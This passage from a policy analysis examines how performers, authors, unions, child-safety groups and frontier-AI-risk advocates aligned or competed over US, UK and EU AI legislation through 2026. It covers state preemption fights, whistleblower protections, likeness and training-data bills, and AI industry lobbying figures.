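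This came closer to an attempt to crowd out frontier risk than anything the unions did in the Senate, since the signatories told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that he was paying too much attention to it. But they also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They asked for seats at the summit rather than its cancellation, and Sunak held it as planned.

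A few unions took positions closer to those of people concerned about frontier risk. SAG-AFTRA and several others supported SB 1047. According to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), its president, Randi Weingarten, said after Schumer's first forum that AI raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind" and compared the rules it needed with airline safety. She specifically worried about displaced workers, inequity and harm to students. At the national security forum, Matthew Biggs, who led a union of engineers and other professionals, wanted humans involved in every decision on national and homeland security.

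The most useful support came from SEIU (2023), a union of over two million service workers, which did not mention catastrophe. It told senators that companies should have to prove their systems were not harmful before releasing them, and that the firms that profit most should bear the liability. It compared AI with medicines, which regulators can keep off the market. Safety researchers had asked for much the same, so a senator could have written one testing law to satisfy both groups. But SEIU also wanted that law to come with stronger bargaining rights, which would probably have lost the law Republican votes.

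### Protecting staff who report dangers

Unions have long defended workers who report unsafe conditions. Regulators of frontier AI depend on such workers because an outside agency can read a company's safety plan but may not know whether staff followed it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking a law. If a company skips a planned test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon, an engineer who tells the government may be revealing a serious danger but no crime, so the company might be free to fire her.

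OpenAI's exit agreements had also put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company, until it dropped those terms in May 2024. A safety researcher would see this as a way to hide dangers, and a union official would recognise the threat to withhold pay from someone who speaks up.

SB 53 gave some of these employees legal protection. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. These measures give the state a way to learn that a company has broken its own safety plan, and make reporting safer for employees. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A union would normally want it to cover everyone at the company, and so should a regulator, because a programmer on another team may be the one who notices a skipped test.

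Some members of Congress also supported the idea. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Its cosponsors included Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons, who had also drafted a bill against unauthorised digital replicas. Their interest in performers evidently did not stop them from backing a measure that safety researchers wanted.

### Job losses and the 2026 elections

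The AFL-CIO launched a "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025. Like frontier-risk groups, it opposed shielding the industry from liability and government oversight, which some politicians wanted. In January 2026 Shuler warned the World Economic Forum in Davos of a revolt if companies used AI to "put people out on the street with no path forward", according to Common Dreams (2026).

Later that year she appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders and other union leaders and called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, published by Sanders' office. Weingarten said that a human being had to be "in charge of society, not a robot, and not a chatbot". Sanders now wanted a pause until displaced workers had a safety net, according to Futurism, whereas the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had wanted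 time to make AI safe.

Campaigners who want a pause for these different reasons would disagree about when to lift it. Generous unemployment benefits could meet Sanders's condition even if nobody knew how to control the next model. A model could also pass every safety test and still replace millions of workers.

The frontier-risk side has also begun to join labour's campaigns. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter urging Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute had added its name by 7 May, after the letter went to Congress. The letter is mainly about how employers use AI. Signing it takes little effort, but the signature suggests that the Future of Life Institute saw workers' complaints as a way to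 gain allies rather than a distraction.

Shuler told the National Press Club that unregulated AI was "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She promised to press both parties, with the midterm elections and the 2028 presidential race in mind, but complained that "no one has the will" to legislate (*AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, National Press Club). The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses that autumn, as well as on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

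Job loss now gives politicians a reason most voters can understand for regulating AI companies, which probably helps the frontier-risk agenda more than it hurts. The two issues could still compete for space in a bill. Shuler called AI "a right now issue" and described software that monitors workers and penalises them for time off task, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*. Congress could address that complaint with a law on workplace monitoring, without requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

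Unions may also divide over anything that slows AI development, because a long pause might protect screenwriters' jobs but cause electricians to lose theirs. The electrical workers' union told the Senate in 2023 that AI would automate some of its members' tasks, but that they were also building and maintaining data centres. It expected an "explosion of work" on the power grid.

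## When federal lawmakers tried to block state AI laws, who defended them?

Performers and unions had won most of their American AI laws in state legislatures, and frontier-risk groups hoped to do the same. All of them stood to lose when Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had questioned Sam Altman about Garth Brooks, did more than anyone else to defeat the attempt.

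The Senate vote is the best evidence that the creators' campaigns supported the frontier-risk agenda. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later, and New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws by June 2026. But Blackburn had several reasons to act, and a year after the vote she was negotiating a package that would have blocked some state AI laws.

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would also have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding or blocking state laws with a federal law is called preemption. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Supporters of the ban said that so many different rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

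Republicans used a budget procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition on federal money. His text of 5 June tied $500 million of new broadband funding to a ten-year pause in state AI regulation. That averages $10 million a state, which California might well have given up to keep its laws. But some Republican senators worried about losing popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

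At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version, a five-year pause that would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. But critics warned that states would still be unable to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). An AI company could have used that phrase to challenge even an exempted law.

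Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The state laws were less safe than the lopsided vote suggests. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republicans, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the provision from the start. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so if they all voted to remove it, those four Republicans would bring the total to 51, a bare majority. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50–50, and a tied amendment fails. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, so she was not necessarily the deciding vote, but Cruz believed the compromise would have "passed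 easily" if she had kept supporting it.

### Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act mattered

Tennessee had passed the Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in 2024, giving people a right over their voice and visual likeness. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains that the law also protects record labels that have contracts with artists. Nashville's country music industry had championed the law because AI tools could copy a singer's voice without consent.

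A federal ban on state AI laws would therefore have put Blackburn at odds with her state's legislature and best-known industry. On the Senate floor she complained that Congress had failed to pass the creators' bills she supported. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said, and named entertainers, podcasters and authors among the people the states were protecting.

The ELVIS Act helps explain why she opposed the original ban, but it explains less well why she abandoned the compromise, which specifically tried to protect that law. She may have thought the exemption was badly written, as she said there were "problems with the language". MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* also quotes her saying that the compromise could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

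Blackburn also said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed measures like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. Neither would give a singer control over a digital replica or require anyone to test a frontier model. She sponsored the children's bill, so she would probably have objected to the ban even if Tennessee had never passed the ELVIS Act.

### The opponents and their reasons

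The opponents ranged from Republican governors to parents suing AI companies, and they were defending different things.

| Opponents | What they wanted to protect | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | States' power to make their own laws | Most of them signed a letter to Congress, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas |
| State legislators | AI laws they had passed or were drafting | A group from both parties lobbied and issued statements |
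| Bereaved parents and child-safety groups | Rules on chatbots and other products that harm children | Parents wrote to lawmakers, and Common Sense Media criticised the ban |
| Privacy and consumer groups | Consumer protection and civil rights | The privacy group EPIC and others opposed the ban |
| Frontier-safety groups | States' ability to hold AI developers to account | AI safety advocates called the ban a gift to the industry |
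| Musicians and other performers | Laws on voices and likenesses | Nashville had won the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn defended in the Senate |
| Unions | Members' jobs and working conditions, among other things | Cruz named a teachers' union leader among those he blamed |

There is little sign that these groups worked as one coalition. The governors were defending their states' authority. Megan Garcia was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Neither argument depended on copyright or on models escaping human control, so a Republican senator could side with the governors without agreeing with a safety researcher about anything else.

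The ban was so broad that it threatened all of the groups, so they did not need to coordinate. A narrower version might have given some of them a reason to stay quiet, and the Cruz–Blackburn compromise was an attempt to do this.

Participants mostly credited politicians. Sanders praised Blackburn for "leading the charge", and EPIC thanked her, Cantwell and two other senators in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz blamed "outside interests", naming China, California's governor, the teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but he left out the Republican governors, who were much harder for him to attack. In these statements, none of the three credited or blamed a record label, the actors' union or a frontier-safety group.

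Public thanks and accusations are poor evidence of who changed a senator's mind. Still, if musicians had rejected a deal meant to satisfy them, Cruz would have had good reason to complain about them. Instead, he said the deal "protected the rights of creative artists". The most likely explanation is that the music industry helped turn Blackburn against the ban, and that child safety and pressure from the states did more to keep her opposed.

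The result still helped frontier-risk groups. State legislators could pass safety laws without risking federal money, and companies had to deal with those laws when they asked Congress for a national standard. The creators' contribution was fairly small and probably unintentional. It also came through a senator who wanted Congress to preempt state laws later, after passing the right federal ones.

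### Likeness and training-data bills in Congress

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act) was the most advanced of the federal bills for creators. It would give everyone in the country, famous or not, a property right in their voice and visual likeness. Websites would have to remove unauthorised replicas, and nobody could sell a tool designed mainly to make them. A website that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill has exceptions for parody, news and documentaries.

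Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored the bill with seven other Democrats and eight Republicans. The actors' union gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter supporting it. YouTube and TikTok also supported it, but NetChoice, a technology trade group, thought websites would remove lawful material to avoid penalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, though several members, including Cruz, still had concerns about free speech.

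Bills on training data got less far. The TRAIN Act would let copyright holders see an AI developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists endorsements from the actors' union, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild. Other proposals would have made developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Two weeks after the moratorium vote, the novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee that he felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. Congress had passed none of these bills by December 2026.

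The TRAIN Act's Senate sponsors included Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff, who also worked on frontier risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hawley was pressing for a vote on an AI bill with Richard Blumenthal. Schiff later introduced a bill to license advanced models. The senators' concern about authors evidently had not replaced their concern about dangerous models.

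### The price of preemption

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that treated performers better than authors. The White House asked Congress to protect people from unauthorised use of their voice or likeness. It considered training AI on copyrighted works lawful, but said the courts should decide and Congress should do nothing to influence them. That would rule out a law making developers pay for training, though Congress could consider helping rightsholders negotiate licences together. In September the Justice Department went further and filed a brief supporting OpenAI against a copyright claim.

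By June the administration was offering to support the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn was leading the negotiations for the Senate. Her spokesperson described the preemption as limited to certain subjects, with protections for "kids, creators, and communities". Blackburn said America needed "one set of rules for AI".

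Her position was consistent with her 2025 objection to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal ones. But it shows how little frontier-risk groups could rely on her, because the bills she wanted in return would protect performers and children, and none would replace a state law on catastrophic risk.

The trade combined measures on likenesses, child safety and preemption in one package, and all three stalled. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says Cruz told President Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

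Blackburn then tried to pass the NO FAKES Act alone. On 30 September she asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a formal vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Coons protested that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The committee had approved the bill without preemption, but the full Senate had not passed it with or without preemption.

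The day before, Cruz had blocked an AI safety bill in the same way. He was stopping both bills, so neither group of supporters was delaying the other's bill.

### Safety duties in exchange for state laws

While Blackburn negotiated for creators and children, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different deal. Their 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June 2026, covered much of the frontier-risk agenda.

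The draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would explain how they protected model weights, responded to serious incidents and handled the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

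In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people used AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would override AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, in practice replacing them with the national rules.

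Performers had less to fear from this proposal than authors did. The ELVIS Act, a law against copying a singer's voice, mainly concerns the use of AI, so it would probably have survived. Authors would have lost AB 2013, which concerns how developers build a model, without getting a federal disclosure rule in exchange.

Frontier-safety groups refused the trade, even though it offered national duties with much larger penalties than SB 53's. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little in return for overriding state laws, including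 those on child safety.

Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The alliance against preemption had stayed together even though the new offer was aimed at one of its members. But the safety groups' published objections were about state powers, children and consumers. These groups do not appear to have raised AB 2013, so authors could not assume they would defend it if a better deal were offered.

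Later versions of Obernolte and Trahan's bill became known as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

### Child safety gets ahead

By mid-July, the House had passed a package on online child safety, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a markup (a committee session for amending and voting on bills) that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

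This is closer to crowding out than anything creators did in Congress. Cruz, a committee chair, had limited time and by his own account chose child safety. He may have had other reasons, since Republicans still disagreed about AI legislation. The delay was also short, and in September he was discussing catastrophic biological and nuclear risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who championed the NO FAKES Act.

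The senators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had published no text and were still arguing about who should test the models. There was also a "great flurry" of copyright activity in Congress that September, according to Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*. Some of that activity may have had little to do with AI, but it does not suggest that either copyright or AI safety was displacing the other.

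On 16 September, 20 organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Carson's group, ARI (2026), asking for binding federal standards and independent audits. They also asked them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm signed alongside Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition brought together frontier-safety, child-safety and consumer groups, but included no union or organisation representing performers or rightsholders. The letter did not mention likenesses or training data.

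### Where the alliance could split

Each of the main proposals protected some of the opponents' interests and left others exposed.

| Proposal | Likeness | Training data | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | State laws blocked | State laws blocked | State laws blocked |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | State laws exempt, subject to the burden test | No known exemption | No known exemption |
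| White House offer, June 2026 | New federal right | No known protection | Some state laws at risk, with no federal replacement announced |
| House draft, June 2026 | State laws on use survive | California's law overridden | State laws replaced by federal duties |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | State laws overridden, with new federal powers |
| Bills pending in December 2026 | No known change | No known change | Stronger state laws survive, with new federal rules |

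A deal like the White House's would make it harder for performers to defend state AI laws. The actors' union supported SB 1047 in 2024, but the NO FAKES Act would give its members something they had sought for years. If Congress offered that act in exchange for overriding SB 53, the union would have to decide whether keeping a law on catastrophic risk was worth giving up the NO FAKES Act. The union never had to make that choice because the package collapsed.

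Frontier-safety groups have opposed preemption so far partly because the federal rules on offer were weak. They would be tempted to accept a bill that gave the government power to block dangerous models, even if it overrode state laws on training data or likenesses. Some might decide that authors could fight for disclosure of training data in court instead.

Both groups' laws are safest if Congress sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, because neither group then has to trade away the other's laws. By December 2026 this approach had gained ground. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws:

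- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, relies on independent organisations to evaluate models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

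Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption a remarkable shift. They mention no provisions on copyright or likenesses in the three bills, so the frontier agenda had moved forward without including the creators' demands. These bills, the NO FAKES Act and the TRAIN Act would all expire when the Congress ended in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

Democrats were about to take control of both houses, so Cruz would no longer chair his committee. He could still object to any request for unanimous consent. If he did, supporters of a likeness law and supporters of a frontier law would both need time for a full Senate debate, and would compete for it more directly than in 2025.

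## How far does the AI industry's own lobbying explain the outcomes?

By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a law on training data. Each issue may have made it harder to legislate on the other, but both kinds of bill could also have failed because AI companies had reasons to oppose them and often did.

One explanation is that frontier-risk proposals stalled because AI companies and their investors fought them, and would have stalled even without campaigns by musicians and unions. This explains some outcomes very well, but it works much less well where companies needed lawmakers to act. In Britain, for example, ministers twice offered AI developers a copyright exception and withdrew it both times.

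### The power to keep a proposal from coming up

A company can lobby against a bill that lawmakers are already considering, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did with SB 1047, or discourage them from considering one at all. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew this distinction in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power". Researchers can study a vetoed bill through letters, votes and the signed veto message. When nobody writes a bill, there are almost no records, so researchers mostly have to ask people who were close to the discussions.

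*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers, advocates and grantmakers. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, while three worked at EU organisations and one worked in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

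The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what they wanted. Interviewees then saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy such as private meetings (13), influence on academics (10) and control of information (9). Only four interviewees picked donations and gifts.

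Fifteen of the 17 interviewees cited agenda-setting, but it was on a list they were shown, and fewer might have raised it unprompted. They also used the term to cover more than which issues get a hearing. Their examples included warnings that regulation would let China take the lead, pressure to regulate uses of AI instead of models, and arguments that drew officials into technical details that companies know best. One interviewee said that "governments are often very deferential to industry" when companies seem to agree.

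AI companies clearly didn't keep frontier risk off the agenda in 2023. Their chief executives signed the extinction statement, and Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing regime. Industry influence better explains why lawmakers who had heard these warnings then settled for voluntary commitments and further study. It also fits Leach's finding that witnesses and senators treated AI as unstoppable.

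Political threats can deter lawmakers before anyone drafts a bill. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a member of Congress decided not to sponsor a testing bill for that reason, there would be no record of it.

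Most of the interviewees worried that companies could capture American AI policy, bending it to serve themselves at the public's expense, but did not think this had already happened. The researchers looked only at corporate influence, so their results cannot show whether companies had more effect than publishers or unions.

### Companies in all three of Kingdon's streams

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the largest technology companies now act in all three of John Kingdon's streams (problems, policies and politics), and that ChatGPT's release increased their power further.

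A poster by Khanal and colleagues describes how companies influence policymaking. They influence which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding universities and running the platforms where news circulates. They influence which policies look practical because governments already rely on their infrastructure and buy their products. In politics, they pay lobbyists, finance political actors and hire former officials.

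Kingdon assumed that the problem, policy and politics streams run largely independently. They are not independent if one company funds the research on a danger, sells the remedy and lobbies the committee. A songwriters' society can campaign in the politics stream, but it has no data centre to offer a ministry. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) extends the idea, using "policy entrepreneur" in Kingdon's sense of someone who spends time and money promoting a proposal.

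This describes the companies' reach well but is less useful for predicting who wins, because those companies had the same reach in Britain when they lost on copyright.

### What the registers show

American lobbyists must file quarterly reports, and several groups have searched these for mentions of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, counts 272 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022 and 566 in 2023. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024, according to Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). That is a rise of 41%, not the 141% given in the article.

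Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted individual lobbyists instead:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, Public Citizen | 272 | 566 | No figure |
| Organisations, OpenSecrets | No figure | 458 | 648 |
| Individual lobbyists, Tanglis and O'Grady | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 |
| Their share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% |

The totals differ partly because the searches covered different topics. Public Citizen included driverless vehicles and facial recognition, and Tanglis and O'Grady added data centres. All the figures rise sharply after ChatGPT's release.

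Public Citizen also sorted the 566 organisations of 2023 by sector. In this table, a lobbyist with two clients counts twice:

| Sector, 2023 | Organisations | Share | Lobbyists hired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 99 | 17% | 699 | 20% |
| Advocacy | 63 | 11% | 425 | 12% |
| Media | 43 | 8% | 235 | 7% |
| Labour unions | 12 | 2% | 79 | 2% |
| All others | 349 | 62% | 1,972 | 58% |

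Media organisations and unions together made up about a tenth of the total. This is the best available estimate of the established coalitions' share, but it is rough. "Media" can cover a film studio and a newspaper that want different laws, and an authors' group might count as advocacy. In their figures for 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady put Meta and Google in the same category as News Corp and Netflix, so the creative sector can't be separated from its opponents. The frontier-risk groups are just as hard to identify among the 63 advocacy organisations.

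Technology companies hired a fifth of the AI lobbyists. Many of the others worked for banks, insurers, hospitals, universities and car makers, which had little obvious stake in whether developers test their models for the ability to help with biological weapons. Intuit, which makes tax software, hired 64 AI lobbyists in 2023, four more than Microsoft. Still, 85% of the lobbyists worked for companies or business groups, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which later opposed SB 1047, hired the most. Of the 50 organisations that hired the most lobbyists, only five, including the AFL-CIO, did not represent corporate interests.

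Lobbying budgets were also uneven. An OpenSecrets article, republished by Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, reports that groups working on AI governance typically spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less on lobbying, while a large defence or technology firm may spend millions. But these totals cover every subject, so Microsoft's $10.1 million in 2025, for example, included lobbying unrelated to AI.

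### Why "lobbied on AI" says so little

Under the instructions in the US House of Representatives' *Page Two*, a lobbyist must report a general issue area from a fixed list, the specific issues or bills, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists involved. The form has no line for whether the client wanted a bill to pass.

Suppose the actors' union hires two lobbyists to support the NO FAKES Act and a technology trade group hires two to oppose it. The register would show four people lobbying on the same bill. A tracker that searches for "artificial intelligence" would count all four as AI lobbyists, along with anyone seeking a contract for military drones.

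The fixed list has no separate entry for AI, so lobbyists choose a broader area and mention AI in their own words, some in much more detail than others. Raw Story reported that in 2023 Microsoft named at least 12 AI bills, while Apple named none and wrote only "Issues related to artificial intelligence and safety". Apple's wording could cover supporting mandatory tests, opposing them or asking what they would involve.

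Better compliance would not solve this, because the disclosure form doesn't require the information one would need. Most lobbyists already fill it in properly. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found documents confirming all the listed issue areas for an estimated 87% of reports.

### Lobbying in Brussels

The companies' positions are better documented in Brussels because some of their papers became public. From January to 12 October 2023, members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. These counts come from *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

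The counts don't separate creators from AI developers, since a record label's trade body would count as industry too. They are also incomplete, because MEPs can still meet lobbyists who are not on the EU's register, as Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* notes.

Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes of the meeting. That approach would have left most model developers unregulated. In a September 2022 paper to EU officials, OpenAI had argued against treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. MEPs considered a high-risk label for such systems in March 2023, the busiest month for meetings, and then chose the lighter duties of Article 28b.

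Corporate Europe Observatory credits the lobbying for that change, and it may be partly right. But Axel Voss, the MEP behind the EU's copyright directive and an ally of rightsholders, also objected that the label would cover activities "that are not risky at all". He wanted the same change as the companies rightsholders were suing, for different reasons.

Later that year Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts who would check models. The final Act doesn't require an outside auditor's approval, so Microsoft got roughly what it wanted on this point. Google, Microsoft and Meta also unsuccessfully opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome".

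In findings published in November 2023, the campaign group concluded that the companies had largely blocked the requirements on foundation models. A month later, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable models, though lobbying had made these duties weaker than some MEPs wanted.

The industry lobby in Brussels also included European companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the start-up Mistral, attacked the proposed rules on foundation models as "counterproductive". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed American lobbying for the position that France, Germany and Italy took in November 2023. But those governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI and had their own reasons to take that position.

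### Did companies promote fear of distant risks?

Some critics think AI companies wanted lawmakers to worry about extinction. In the simplest version of this argument, a large company supports strict rules because it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot. A hypothetical licence costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

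Another version adds a motive to the distraction argument. It holds that companies issue warnings to look responsible and to draw attention away from the harm their products already cause. Swoboda and colleagues trace this version to the philosopher David Thorstad, among others.

There is some evidence for both, starting with the extinction statement and Altman's request for licences. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in a general argument about capture that it also applies to AI, points out that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn for help to the companies that build it. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lobbyists have made "education" a main part of their work in Washington, where academics and nonprofits struggle to keep up with the technology.

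But companies that warned in general terms about catastrophe often opposed rules meant to prevent it. Around the time Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI, he said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. TIME (2024) reported that companies tended to favour permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. A company trying to shut out competitors would probably have welcomed at least some of these laws.

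The frontier bills were also poorly designed for limiting competition. SB 1047 and SB 53 both put their main duties on the largest developers, so most start-ups had little to fear from them. Only three of the interviewees in the 2024 study discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

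A company may still welcome alarm about AI while opposing regulation. Its warnings can earn its chief executive an invitation to testify, and its lobbyists can then oppose each bill. But this theory is hard to disprove, because it fits a company that supports a safety law as well as one that fights it.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that companies influenced regulation by acting first. They wrote their own safety policies and made voluntary commitments before legislators had agreed on binding rules, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 and the planned short British bill both built on what companies had already promised or were already doing. Both added little to what the industry had already suggested, though such laws still constrain a company that wants to abandon its promises.

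Opponents of regulation also used the capture argument. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen Horowitz's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into language models as one of several corporate accusations of capture that seem self-serving. The committee later warned ministers about capture and about focusing too narrowly on high-stakes safety, but it had heard from many other witnesses, so one investor's submission explains little of its position. Still, the argument that companies exaggerate catastrophic risk could weaken support for frontier rules even when an investor in AI companies made it.

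Creators could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists media companies among the many interests that might try to influence an AI agency. If an agency were responsible for both model testing and training data, its staff could spend most of their time on publishers' complaints, because publishers have lawyers and specific grievances, while no AI-enabled pandemic has yet occurred to prompt complaints.

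### Money in the 2026 midterms

Technology companies had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections by the spring, according to an analysis by the campaign-finance group Issue One, reported in Tech Oversight Project's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts supporting or attacking candidates but cannot give them money directly. The companies have other political interests, so the whole sum cannot be counted as spending against AI safety laws.

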